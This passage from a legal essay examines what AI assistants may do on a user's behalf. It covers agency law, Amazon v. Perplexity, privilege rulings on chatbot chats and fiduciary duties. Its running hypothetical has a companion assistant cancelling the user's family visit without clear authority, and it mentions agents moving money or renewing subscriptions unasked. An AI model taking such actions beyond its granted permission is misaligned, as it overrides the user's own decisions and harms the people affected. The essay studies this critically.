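The bond is different too. A father and daughter each know the other as someone with a history in the family, and if she takes his money, his relatives can confront her and a court can make her repay it. Dana's affection may be just as strong, but she feels it for a product that can't be held responsible for anything, and the company responsible for the product may know nothing about their conversations.

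The provider can also create the bond, for instance by making the assistant's replies warmer, as Kirk and colleagues did in their trial. If attachment were enough to presume consent, a company could widen its product's authority over customers by making its replies more affectionate. The company would then be granting itself permission, so the rule would not be based on the customer's consent.

A close relationship can still be good evidence of what someone wants. After eight months, the assistant may predict Dana's answer fairly well, but a prediction that she would say yes is different from her saying it. Park and colleagues' participants were warier of letting an AI act than of consulting it, so they seem to care about this difference.

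### Why a program counts as an instrument

The assistant can't legally be an agent, because an agent has to be a person or an organisation with legal capacity. A comment in the *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A program also can't agree to the role, or pay if it breaks its duties to the principal, as an agent must.

An agent's agreement matters in law partly because it makes him responsible for what he does next. When a program writes "I agree", nobody takes on any responsibility unless the words also commit its provider. This is a reason to call the program a mere instrument, even though it can discuss the terms of its appointment and some current systems probably follow instructions better than some human agents would.

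Legislators addressed automated transactions in the 1990s, when the main examples were online shops and ordering systems. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that can start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing each step. The name is misleading, because the drafters' notes describe such a program as a tool of whoever uses it. Under the Act, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly stops courts from rejecting a contract merely because a program helped form it, provided the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

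Neither statute explains in detail when an action is attributable. The Uniform Act attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and lets the other side prove this in any way. Proof is easy when a customer sets a program to reorder printer ink every month, but much harder when she gives an assistant a vague goal and it chooses the means. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously as well as automatically, and left it to the courts to adapt.

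Treating the program as a tool can leave a user worse off than a principal with a human agent. If Marcus sells Dana's bicycle without permission, she can argue that he exceeded his authority. If her AI assistant buys a second bicycle, the seller can argue that she bought it herself, using a tool she chose. The Uniform Act gives some help to a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program, if the program gave them no chance to correct it. It has no similar rule for mistakes by Dana's own program, so she would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

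Holding Dana to that purchase would not show that she had agreed to it. If her car rolls down a hill and hits a fence, she may have to pay for the damage even though she never decided to hit it. Attribution protects the other party to a transaction, who can't see what Dana told her software. Whether she gave permission is a separate question between her and the provider.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

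Even when a user clearly permits an assistant to act, someone else may refuse to allow it. The main American case on this concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with a built-in assistant that can shop. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that when a user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

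Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow this. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

Amazon won at first, when a district judge issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity on March 9, 2026. She found that Perplexity probably lacked authorisation because Amazon had not given it. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that she held this to be true whether or not users had let the assistant into their own accounts. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she relied on an earlier case that Facebook had won against the company Power Ventures.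 The appeal court suspended the injunction while it considered the case.

On August 4 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals cancelled the injunction. The statute punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes their description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On the evidence before them, the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could criminalise ordinary people who shop with an AI browser.

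The court decided that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers at all, so it did not need to weigh the user's permission against Amazon's refusal. In a footnote, it said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. It also declined to decide whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, such as tort. Ropes & Gray note that the outcome depended on Comet's design and might differ for an assistant that contacts a shop directly from its provider's servers.

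On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear its case against Perplexity, FindLaw reports, but the court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity and blocked Muse, a new assistant from Meta. Both moves rest on contract law, Constantin explains in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a popup message that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

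That popup brings users into the dispute. In a comment on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for them, since Amazon might bring claims against them if they are the ones accessing the site. He says that people can't research the terms of every site before sending an assistant there, but also that Amazon had stated its wishes plainly and one might expect the law to respect them.

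Ordinary agency gives some support to Amazon's position. Dana's authorisation lets Marcus speak for her, but it doesn't oblige a car dealer to talk to him. Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. According to Jones Day, Perplexity replies that Amazon wants to suppress a rival that gets in the way of its advertising and upselling. That may be a good reason for competition law to limit such refusals, but it wouldn't make Dana's permission binding on Amazon, because she can only delegate powers she has.

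### The cancelled visit

Dana's message to her sister formed no contract, and the electronic transactions statutes cover business and government dealings, not family plans. A court would probably never hear about the message. But what Dana had permitted the assistant to do still matters to her and her sister, and that depends on what she told it.

| What Dana has done or said | Does it cover cancelling the visit? |
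|---|---|
| Connected her messaging account | No. The assistant can now send messages, but she hasn't said which ones |
| "Keep track of who's coming and when" | No. This lets it read and record her plans, not change them |
| "Turn down invitations when my week is full" | Probably not. She had already agreed to this visit, and her sister is family |
| "If I'm still working on Friday night, tell my sister not to come" | Yes, but only if she is still working on Friday night |
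| "Tell my sister not to come this weekend" | Yes, for this weekend |

The third instruction is the most realistic and causes the most trouble. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine a similar case, a "Secretary Agent" that handles a research leader's correspondence and declines low-priority requests. It deals with dozens of items an hour, so approving each one would defeat the purpose of having it. They propose that the user set an agenda in advance, with rules, limits, values and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. Afterwards, the user inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

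Baum and colleagues distinguish the immediate reasons for an action from the broader plans and values behind it. A full calendar is an immediate reason to cancel, but not if Dana invited her sister to mend a quarrel. A human secretary learns these broader reasons by working with someone and can talk them over when unsure. Baum and colleagues argue that users can't count on an AI agent to do this, so they have to spell out their broader reasons.

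Their account also helps identify what went wrong. Dana may have failed to exempt her family from the rule about invitations. The system may have misread "invitations" to include visits she had already arranged. It may have broken a rule about asking first. Or it may have been cancelling things for weeks while she never looked at the record. Only the first and last could be her oversight, and even then the provider might have made the settings hard to find.

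Baum and colleagues think that a user who sets the agenda is answerable for what the agent does even when she isn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. That seems reasonable for a research leader who has written rules for her correspondence. It is harder to accept for Dana, who made friends with an AI companion and at some point tapped "allow" when it asked for access to her messages. She owes her sister an explanation, but the provider should answer to Dana for the missing limits unless it gave her a real opportunity to set them.

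Dana might sensibly let the assistant confirm arrangements she has already made and turn down strangers, but require it to ask before changing any plan with her family. The permission might also expire after a month, so that she has to reconsider it. The students who wanted OpenClaw to ask before it emailed a professor would probably have welcomed something similar.

Dana should need only to say "Don't message my sister again" to revoke the permission, just as she would with Marcus. But the assistant may still be able to message her sister, because the system could lose track of the instruction or misapply it. Dana should therefore also disconnect the messaging account or remove her sister from the contacts the assistant can reach. She should also tell her sister, who will otherwise keep assuming that messages from Dana's number come from Dana.

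None of this takes back the message that has already been sent. If Dana reads it the next morning and is relieved, she can adopt the decision as her own, which agency lawyers call ratification. She has to know what the message said to ratify it, and approving one cancellation doesn't authorise the next. But if she keeps letting such messages stand, her silence will begin to look like permission.

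## What professionals may decide for the people who trust them

Professionals make many decisions without asking the people they serve. A surgeon chooses the stitches while the patient is unconscious, and a lawyer objects in court without consulting her client each time. Their power to do this mostly doesn't come from being trusted, which weakens the argument that Dana's assistant has grown into a similar role because it knows her affairs and she relies on its advice. The rules below are largely American.

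| Role | Where the power comes from | May decide alone | Needs permission | What enforces the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | The patient's consent | Diagnosis, technique, which treatments to offer | Any operation or other significant treatment | Courts, licensing boards |
| Lawyer | The client's decision to hire her | Most tactics, after consulting the client | Settling; in criminal cases, the plea, giving up a jury, testifying | Courts, disciplinary bodies |
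| Psychotherapist | The client's consent | Method, and when therapy has stopped helping | Starting therapy; telling others what the client said, with a few exceptions | Licensing boards, courts, sometimes criminal law |
| Stockbroker | The customer's order, or a written grant of discretion | With the grant, what to trade and when | Without the grant, every trade | The firm's supervisors, regulators |
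| Guardian | A court order | Whatever the court has delegated | The court's approval for some acts | The court |
| Trustee | The document that creates the trust | Investments and payments within its terms | Anything outside those terms | Beneficiaries, who can sue |

### Consent, written grants and court orders

Anna Mohr agreed to let a Minnesota surgeon operate on her right ear. Once she was under anaesthetic, he found that the left ear was worse and operated on that one instead. He did it skilfully, and her family doctor watched without objecting. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), the state's supreme court held that operating on the left ear without her consent was still battery.

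Consent also requires an explanation. Under *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), which many American courts follow, a doctor must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think important. Under the UK Supreme Court's 2015 *Montgomery* ruling, a doctor must also disclose any risk that they know, or ought to know, would matter to the particular patient. After eight months of conversation, Dana's assistant might be better than a hurried doctor at explaining the risks that matter to her. It could remind her that she was keeping the $2,000 for a trip, but she would still have to give or refuse consent.

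Lawyers have more discretion. Under Rule 1.2 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which nearly every state has adopted in some form, the client sets the objectives and the lawyer must consult her about the means. The lawyer may take steps that the client has implicitly authorised by hiring him. Only the client can decide whether to settle or, in a criminal case, how to plead, whether to give up a jury and whether to testify. According to the official comments, lawyers usually defer to clients about expense and harm to third parties. By that standard, Dana should make the decisions that affect her savings or her sister.

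The Supreme Court enforced this division in *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018). Robert McCoy, on trial for three murders, insisted that he was innocent. His lawyer thought the evidence against him was overwhelming and told the jury that McCoy had killed the victims, hoping to save him from a death sentence. The jury sentenced him to death. The Court ordered a new trial because the choice to admit guilt belonged to McCoy, even if the lawyer's plan was sensible.

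Under Rule 1.14, a lawyer whose client has trouble deciding for herself must keep the relationship as normal as possible. If she is at risk of substantial harm and can't protect her own interests, the lawyer may take protective steps, such as consulting her family or asking a court to appoint a guardian. A lawyer who doubts his client's judgement may therefore look for someone with authority over her affairs, but his doubts don't give him that authority.

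Stockbrokers need the most paperwork. Rule 3260 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, forbids a broker to trade at his discretion unless the customer has authorised a named person in writing and the firm has accepted the account in writing. A supervisor must then promptly approve each discretionary order and review the account often, partly to catch brokers who trade too much in order to earn commission. A small exception lets a customer who orders a definite amount of a particular stock leave the price and timing to the broker, normally until the end of that day. A broker who moved Dana's money without written authority would break the rule even if she made a profit.

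Guardians can do most of what Dana's assistant did. They can manage another adult's money and make personal decisions for her, including ones she dislikes. But as Frolik (2007) explains in *Is a Guardian the Alter Ego of the Ward?*, all of a guardian's power comes from the court that appoints him. Courts usually appoint a guardian because the person in his care, the ward, can no longer make those decisions. The court can forbid some acts and require him to seek approval for others. A trustee is freer, because his power comes from a private document and courts usually step in only when something goes wrong.

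Courts often expect a guardian to do what the ward would have wanted. Frolik traces this test to an English case of 1816, in which a court let a guardian give some of a ward's surplus income to needy relatives because the ward would probably have done so. He doubts that anyone can know for certain what a ward would have wanted, and contrasts this test with asking what is in the ward's best interests. Both tests only guide someone whom a court has already appointed.

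### Psychotherapy and transference

Of these professions, the psychotherapist's role is the most like a companion chatbot's. A client may talk about herself every week for years to someone who listens, remembers and doesn't ask for sympathy in return. She may say things she has never told her husband. Yet the therapist has no general power to manage the client's affairs.

Part of the reason is transference, in which a patient redirects feelings about other people, often a parent, to the therapist. Sigmund Freud noticed that patients came to love or resent their analysts for reasons that had little to do with the analysts. In a 1915 paper on patients who fall in love during treatment, he warned analysts not to attribute the love to their own charms, because the treatment causes it. He advised them to help the patient understand her love, without returning it or telling her to suppress it.

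Many therapists today make little use of Freud's theory, but they too must follow strict rules against exploiting clients. The American Psychological Association's ethics code bans sex with current clients, and with former clients for at least two years after therapy ends. Even then, the code allows sex only in very unusual circumstances, and the psychologist must show that the relationship isn't exploitative. The American Psychiatric Association bans sex with former patients permanently. In Wisconsin and Minnesota, it is a crime for a therapist to have sex with a current patient, even if the patient consents.

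Besides sex with clients, the psychologists' code forbids other second relationships with them, such as a business partnership, if these could reasonably be expected to impair the psychologist's judgement or lead to exploitation. Psychologists must also end therapy once the client clearly no longer needs it or is unlikely to benefit, even though they lose income by doing so.

In *Zipkin v. Freeman* (1968), the Missouri Supreme Court considered a psychiatrist who had begun an affair with a patient and persuaded her to leave her husband and invest money with him. The court thought he would have harmed her even if a chaperone had come on their trips and they had gone ballroom dancing instead of having sex. In *Simmons v. United States* (1986), a federal appeals court considered a similar affair. It observed that lawyers and ministers can also exploit people who trust them, but their services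 don't depend on handling transference as therapy does, so a therapist who exploits transference is misusing the treatment itself.

A client's devotion to her therapist is poor evidence that she has good reason to let the therapist make decisions for her. Some of that devotion may come from feelings about her father, and the treatment helped to produce it. Therapy also usually aims to help her run her own life, which is harder if the therapist runs it for her. Some therapists do give instructions. A cognitive behavioural therapist may ask a client who fears lifts to ride in one before the next session, but the client has agreed to the exercise and can still refuse to do it.

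Feelings for a chatbot may not be transference in Freud's sense, but much of this reasoning still applies because a chatbot's provider can also help produce the attachment, as Kirk and colleagues did by making replies warmer. When a client falls in love with her therapist, the therapist should keep the boundary and help her think about what is happening, whereas a companion chatbot designed for romance responds with affection.

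One objection is that most people who want a chatbot boyfriend aren't seeking treatment, so there is no therapy for the romance to disrupt. An adult may reasonably enjoy a romance with a machine, and the rules on therapists don't show that romantic chatbots are wrong. But the rules do suggest that a system which encourages someone's love shouldn't also handle her money. Dana's assistant is her confidant, her secretary and a seller of its own subscription. A psychologist who took on all three roles would probably be in trouble even if no money went missing.

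### *United States v. Heppner*

American law also lets clients keep certain confidential conversations with some professionals out of court. This privilege doesn't authorise the professional to act, so conversations with a chatbot could be privileged even if the chatbot had no power over its user's affairs. But the rulings on privilege show whether courts are willing to treat trust in a chatbot like trust in a professional.

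The first major case concerned Bradley Heppner, a financial executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. He used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence when he already had lawyers and knew he was the target of an investigation. The lawyers had not told him to do this, though he later shared the reports with them. Federal agents arrested him and seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude.

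In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read the defendant's exchanges with an AI chatbot. Attorney-client privilege covers communications that are between a client and a lawyer, confidential, and made for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff found that the exchanges lacked at least two of these elements, if not all three.

Rakoff began by noting that Claude is not a lawyer. Some commentators had compared it to a word processor, but he answered that using a word processor isn't automatically privileged either. He added that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", such as one with "a licensed professional who owes fiduciary duties and is subject to discipline". In his view, no such relationship could exist between a user and Claude.

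He also found that the chats were not confidential. Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collected their conversations, used them for training and might disclose them to others, including government regulators. If Heppner had typed in anything his lawyers had told him in confidence, he had given up the privilege over that information too.

Rakoff found the purpose of the chats harder to decide, because Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude to talk to them. But they hadn't directed him to, so the relevant question was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself. Claude disclaims giving legal advice, and when prosecutors asked whether it could, it replied that it wasn't a lawyer and recommended finding one. Rakoff suggested that the result might have been different if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, because it might then have served as their agent.

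Rakoff took his words about human relationships from Robbins, who argues in *Against an AI Privilege* that privilege protects relationships, not functions. A calculator can do some of an accountant's work, but nobody proposes a calculator privilege. Robbins adds that the Supreme Court has never created a privilege just because people find a kind of conversation intimate. On this view, it would make no difference if someone trusted Claude more than any lawyer she could afford, because privilege depends on the listener having a duty of secrecy and on someone being able to punish a breach.

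Robbins takes seriously the people who tell chatbots about trauma or suicidal thoughts because they can't afford therapy or are ashamed to seek it. He proposes laws that would protect their secrets without treating the chatbot as a therapist. The laws would limit what providers may keep and use, with narrow, court-supervised access in emergencies.

### What critics dispute

*AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) agrees with the result. If Heppner had confided in a knowledgeable friend who wasn't a lawyer, the privilege wouldn't have covered that either. But the paper objects to making confidentiality depend on a privacy policy that few people read. Many cloud services have similar terms, and lawyers store privileged files on them every day. The paper also argues that Rakoff is inconsistent, because he treats Claude as software when denying that it is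 a professional, but as a third party when discussing whether Heppner kept his conversations confidential.

The main concern is for poorer clients. A client who pays a legal interpreter $50 to $150 an hour keeps attorney-client privilege, but one who uses an AI translator might lose it.

Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs a company that makes AI for courts, go further. According to *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, 2026), they argue that Rakoff treated Claude as a person in the conversation when it is only a tool. They say Claude can't testify or choose to betray a secret, so typing into it shouldn't count as telling anyone. Langan and colleagues reply that models sometimes reproduce text from their training data, so a distinctive secret could in theory reach another user. They add that a chatbot that remembers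 past conversations is harder to dismiss as a mere tool.

Roth and Wexler, in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, argue that Rakoff applied the wrong test. Courts already extend the privilege to some outsiders, such as interpreters and accountants, when the client needs them to get legal help. Under the leading case, *United States v. Kovel* (1961), it makes no significant difference whether the lawyer sends the client to an interpreter or the client brings one along. So the privilege might cover a person who uses a chatbot to put her story into words her lawyer will understand, even if the lawyer never suggested it.

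This seems to fit how people use chatbots better, and it avoids the question of whether Claude is a tool or a person. But it offers little to someone who wants to treat the chatbot as a professional. Roth and Wexler still tie the privilege to a human lawyer whom the client is trying to consult, so their test doesn't help someone who confides in the chatbot without ever meaning to see a lawyer.

### Later rulings

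Most later rulings concern a different protection, the work-product doctrine, which shields material that people prepare for a lawsuit. Rakoff denied Heppner this protection as well, because his lawyers hadn't asked for the documents and the documents didn't reflect the lawyers' strategy. A tracker by the law firm Crowell (2026) shows that other courts have been more willing to grant it.

On February 10, the same day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a Michigan judge protected the ChatGPT materials of Sohyon Warner, who was representing herself in an employment case. The judge reasoned that AI programs are "tools, not persons", so using one doesn't disclose anything to an opponent. In March a Colorado court followed this reasoning in *Morgan v. V2X*, but made the plaintiff say which AI tool he had used.

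*When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes two state court rulings from June. In the *Tate* case, a Texas court protected most of a company's ChatGPT conversations about its lawsuit, even though the company had lawyers. In *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York judge blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for everything in a man's ChatGPT account. The man, who was representing himself, compared using ChatGPT to scribbling on a legal pad. The judge thought it "entirely reasonable" to expect some privacy when using such tools.

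In October, a Florida court took a middle course. The defendant wanted to protect all his communications with AI models, but according to Crowell, the court told him to show that he had prepared each document for litigation. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*, written before that ruling, counted at least eight opinions in about four months. All came from trial-level judges, so none binds other courts. In one, a woman suing Delta Air Lines kept ChatGPT open while the airline's lawyers questioned her under oath, and claimed attorney-client privilege when they asked whether she was consulting it. The court told her there was no privilege without an attorney.

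So users have done best in court when judges have treated the chatbot much like a notepad. This protects the user's own preparation for a case but gives the chatbot no professional standing. If Dana were in a lawsuit, privilege would normally cover what she had told a therapist. She would probably have to hand over the same words typed to her assistant if they were relevant, unless she had written them to prepare her case.

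A user can breach a duty of secrecy by giving a tool access to confidential files. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports a December ruling against Alan Tillman, whom Airbnb had sued over a trademark. A court order required safeguards before anyone gave Airbnb's confidential files to an AI. Tillman let Codex, an OpenAI program, work in a folder that held the files, and argued that he had uploaded nothing because they stayed on his own drive. The judge held that giving the program access was enough to break the order.

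### Chatbots that claim a licence

A chatbot can write that it is a licensed psychologist, and a lonely user may believe it. In response, several states, including Illinois, Nevada and Utah, bar AI from providing therapy independently but allow limited uses under rules on disclosure and privacy, according to MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026*.

Illinois lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative work, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients on its own. Nevada forbids providers from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental health care. California has barred AI companies from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed health professional is giving the advice.

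The Federal Trade Commission polices false claims more generally. It said DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", had never tested whether its answers were as good as a human lawyer's. A 2025 order required the company to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence.

These laws deal with a real deception, but Dana's assistant might comply with most of them. It has never called itself a therapist, and she may not think of their talks as therapy. A provider can avoid professional titles and still give its product a manner that makes people confide in it as they would in a therapist.

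### Money and machine advisers

Software has come closest to a professional role in financial advice. A robo-adviser asks a customer about her age, income and tolerance for losses, then invests her money in a suitable mix of funds. In the United States, the company behind it normally registers as an investment adviser and owes her a fiduciary duty. The customer grants the power to trade when she signs up, and the company is responsible for how its program uses that power.

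Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ask whether language models could meet the same standard. Their abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Lo & Ross on Large Language Models and Fiduciary Duty* (2026), compares them with older robo-advisers on the duties of care and loyalty. Lo and Ross propose research on ethical frameworks, "compliance modules" and rules that regulators and developers would design together. They hope this work would give more people access to trustworthy financial advice and offer lessons for other professions.

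A language model might well give better advice than a questionnaire, since a customer can tell it that she is lying awake over a debt. It can also produce advice that nobody at the company anticipated, which makes that advice harder to check for care and loyalty. Either way, the customer would have to grant the power to trade.

### Which safeguards a chatbot could match

Providers could copy many professional safeguards now. An assistant could ask for consent before each significant act, as a surgeon does, and explain the risks that matter to this user. The user could grant its powers in writing, naming particular accounts and setting limits, and a person at the provider could review how it uses those powers, much as a broker's supervisor does. The provider could also promise not to train on what users say in confidence, and could keep romantic interaction out of any system that handles money.

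Software could do better than people in some ways. A provider can test a model on thousands of difficult conversations before releasing it, while a new therapist learns partly on her first clients. A chatbot can also keep a complete record of what it said, which would help a client with a complaint, though an opponent in court could also demand more material.

Professional discipline is harder to copy for chatbots. If a therapist exploits a client, an independent board can take away her licence, and she can lose her living. A chatbot has no livelihood to lose, and although regulators can fine its provider, the provider writes the privacy policy, can change it, and often earns more when users stay longer. For this reason, some scholars want the law to impose duties of loyalty on AI companies. Another solution is to put a licensed person in charge, as Illinois requires for therapy, but then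 the client relies on that person's licence and duties, and the chatbot is the therapist's tool.

Suppose, though, that a state did license Dana's assistant as a therapist, and it met every professional standard. It would have to keep her secrets, apart from exceptions such as a therapist's duty to protect people in serious danger. It still couldn't cancel her sister's visit, charge her for another year of sessions she hadn't agreed to, or move her savings, and neither could a human therapist who had seen her every week for eight months.

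## What the law makes of a close relationship

Suppose Dana's friend Marcus has advised her about money for years. He has no licence and charges nothing, and she usually does what he suggests. If he talks her into investing in a business that secretly pays him, a court may hold him to some of a trustee's duties. If she gives him most of her savings, a court may ask whether she did so freely. Their close relationship can therefore place legal limits on Marcus, but it does not give him any power to act for Dana.

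### Fiduciary duties without a recognised role

A judge can find that a relationship is fiduciary on the facts of the case even if it falls outside the standard fiduciary categories. Leib, in *Friends as Fiduciaries* (2009), explains that American courts often call this a confidential relationship. They normally look for trust on one side plus something more, such as dominance, expertise or unusual vulnerability.

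Patricia Burdett took an accounting class, befriended the teacher and hired him to prepare her tax returns. When she asked him where to invest, he recommended a series of ventures in which he had conflicts of interest. After the investments collapsed, a federal appeals court held in *Burdett v. Miller* (1992) that he had been her fiduciary, even though he never had discretion over her money. Laby notes in *Advisors as Fiduciaries* (2020) that the accountant had cultivated her trust, presented himself as an expert and encouraged her to take his advice without asking questions.

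Canadian judges once took a similarly generous view. In *Hodgkinson v. Simms* (1994), an accountant recommended property investments without telling his client that the developers were paying him. The majority thought that trust, confidentiality and a complex subject could make it reasonable for a client to expect an adviser to put the client's interests first.

But in *Galambos v. Perez* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada required more than that. Estela Perez, a bookkeeper, had lent about $200,000 without security to the law firm of the man she worked for and admired. When the firm failed, she argued that he had owed her a fiduciary duty. According to York University's *Galambos v Perez* (2009), the judges held that even a reasonable expectation that he would act in her interests was not enough, because he had never undertaken to do so. The Ontario Bar Association's *Case Summary Galambos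 v Perez, 2009 SCC 48* adds that a fiduciary must also have a discretionary power to affect the other person's interests, and Perez had kept making her own decisions.

The UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Ltd* (2025). People who had bought cars on credit complained that lenders had paid the dealers commission for arranging it. The court held that the dealers owed their customers no duty of loyalty. One Essex Court, the chambers whose barristers acted for the winning lender, explains that dealers are salesmen acting for themselves, and that a customer's trust or a promise to recommend the best deal doesn't make them fiduciaries. CMS's *Secret commissions* quotes the court's view that trust and confidence are "the consequence, and not the cause, of a fiduciary duty". The court said the same of vulnerability. One buyer won, but under a consumer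 credit statute.

Australia's High Court also declined in 2025 to make vulnerability the test, as Clover Alcolea notes. So in these three countries, Marcus would probably owe Dana a fiduciary duty only if he committed, through his words or conduct, to act for her. The Canadian judges accepted that such a commitment can be implied.

### What the duty rests on

Legal scholars disagree about whether trust creates the duty. Robert Flannigan thinks it does. In a passage Miller quotes, he says the source of the obligation "is the trust which one person places in another". People have to let others do things for them, and those others may be tempted to keep some of the benefit, so courts created a rule to deter this. If Flannigan is right, Marcus owes Dana loyalty because she trusts him with her savings.

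Miller replies that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fiduciary duty. A guardian owes loyalty even to a ward who has never met or trusted him, and people often trust a builder or a business contact who owes them only what their contract says. Miller adds that philosophers disagree about what trust is, that its value depends on its purpose, and that nobody has shown that fiduciary duties make people more trusting. In his view the duty comes from the fiduciary's power, so Marcus would owe it if Dana had authorised him to invest for her, whether or not she trusted him.

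Flannigan could answer that he means trust in someone to act on one's behalf, which is different from trusting a builder to turn up on Monday. That seems fair, but the answer depends on what the trusted person has agreed to do, so trust alone no longer explains the duty. Miller (2021), in *The Morality of Fiduciary Law*, does include trust among the values the law may serve, along with others such as autonomy and care for people in need.

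Tamar Frankel argues that a fiduciary's duty doesn't depend on whether the beneficiary trusts the fiduciary. She says that fiduciaries should be "trustworthy, not necessarily trusted", and that their duties entitle people to trust them. A lawyer owes the same loyalty to a client who checks every bill as to one who trusts her completely. This fits how courts treat established fiduciaries, but it doesn't establish whether Marcus has become one.

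James Edelman argued in 2010 that fiduciary duties are simply express or implied terms of a voluntary undertaking. On this view, a doctor and a company director owe different duties because they have undertaken different things. Thomas Gallanis, who reviewed the article for the journal Jotwell, liked it but had two doubts. He noted that English lawyers mostly explain a trustee's duties by the property he holds, and that courts sometimes impose a constructive trust, which requires a person to hold property for someone else even though he never undertook anything.

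Edelman's account matches the recent Canadian and British rulings better than Flannigan's does. It also gives people fair warning, since nobody becomes a fiduciary just because someone else has grown fond of them. However, under this account, an adviser who works hard to win someone's trust but carefully avoids making promises may not count as a fiduciary.

### Trusted advice and effective power

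Advisers are a problem for Miller's theory too. Burdett's accountant had no authority over her money, and American investment advisers owe fiduciary duties under federal law even when the client decides on every trade. Laby concludes that these duties rest on trust, because an adviser who offers expert guidance invites the client to rely on him, and conflicted advice could then harm her.

In *Trust and Advice* (2020), Andrew Gold tries to explain the adviser's duties through both trust and power. His argument depends on thick trust, which involves believing in someone's goodwill or good character and not just in their incentives. A client who trusts her adviser in this way tends to become epistemically dependent on him, which gives him effective power over her even though she still signs every form herself. Gold reasons that the adviser should have to use this power loyally, because anyone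 with power over another person's affairs should.

Gold thinks the law can treat all advisers of a certain kind as fiduciaries if their clients are likely enough to become epistemically dependent on them. A court doesn't have to examine how dependent each client is, so even an adviser whose client regularly argues with him can count as a fiduciary. For a relationship outside the usual categories, a judge has to look for thick trust between the particular people involved.

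Gold responds to the concern that this is unfair to Marcus, who never agreed to any duty, by drawing on the philosopher David Owens's idea of "involvements". These are relationships that people enter voluntarily, but often at no precise moment, and can generally recognise when they are in them. Miller and Harding explain that Gold treats deep trust as a kind of notice. If Marcus has watched Dana follow his advice for years without question, he can't convincingly say he had no idea she expected him to put her first.

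Laby doubts that giving advice amounts to control. Advisers often set out several options with the advantages of each, and the client then chooses. A client whose lawyer has just explained three ways to settle a dispute may have more control over her affairs than before. Laby is right about many clients, but Gold's argument is strongest for those who have stopped judging the advice for themselves. Sharma and colleagues found users who sent Claude's messages word for word, then came straight back for the next one. These users seem closer to that second group.

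Even so, Gold treats the adviser's effective power as a danger that justifies imposing duties on the adviser, and those duties don't increase that power. If Burdett's accountant had moved her money himself without asking her, his influence over her would not have been a defence.

Not every piece of advice creates a fiduciary duty either. Laby imagines a waiter who recommends a dirty hotel because it pays him for referrals. The waiter has behaved badly, but a court probably wouldn't call him a fiduciary. Laby suggests asking how the adviser presents himself, whether advice is central to the relationship, and whether he charges for it. All three factors might weigh against finding that Marcus owes Dana a fiduciary duty, since he has never claimed to be an expert or charged her.

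### Leib's case for treating friends as fiduciaries

Leib would hold Marcus to fiduciary duties because Marcus is a close friend. Leib imagines two academics, John and David, who have talked for years about starting an environmentally friendly drinks company in China. While John is away doing research, David takes the idea to a wealthy acquaintance, who sets up the company and gives David a contract worth a million dollars. John has no contract with David and probably no property right in the idea, but Leib thinks he should be able to sue David for disloyalty.

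American courts have long disagreed about whether the law should protect people who trust their friends. In *Hemingway v. Coleman* (1881), a Connecticut woman had made a contract of sale with a man she believed to be her honest friend, and the court told her that "friendship is unknown to law or equity". But in *Gray v. Reeves* (1912), Washington's supreme court protected a successful businessman who had believed a friend's promises about a mining investment. It reasoned that friendship "disarms caution", and that refusing to help him would make having friends a liability. In a 1981 Pennsylvania case, the court required younger neighbours who had befriended an elderly woman to give her a fair price when they dealt with her.

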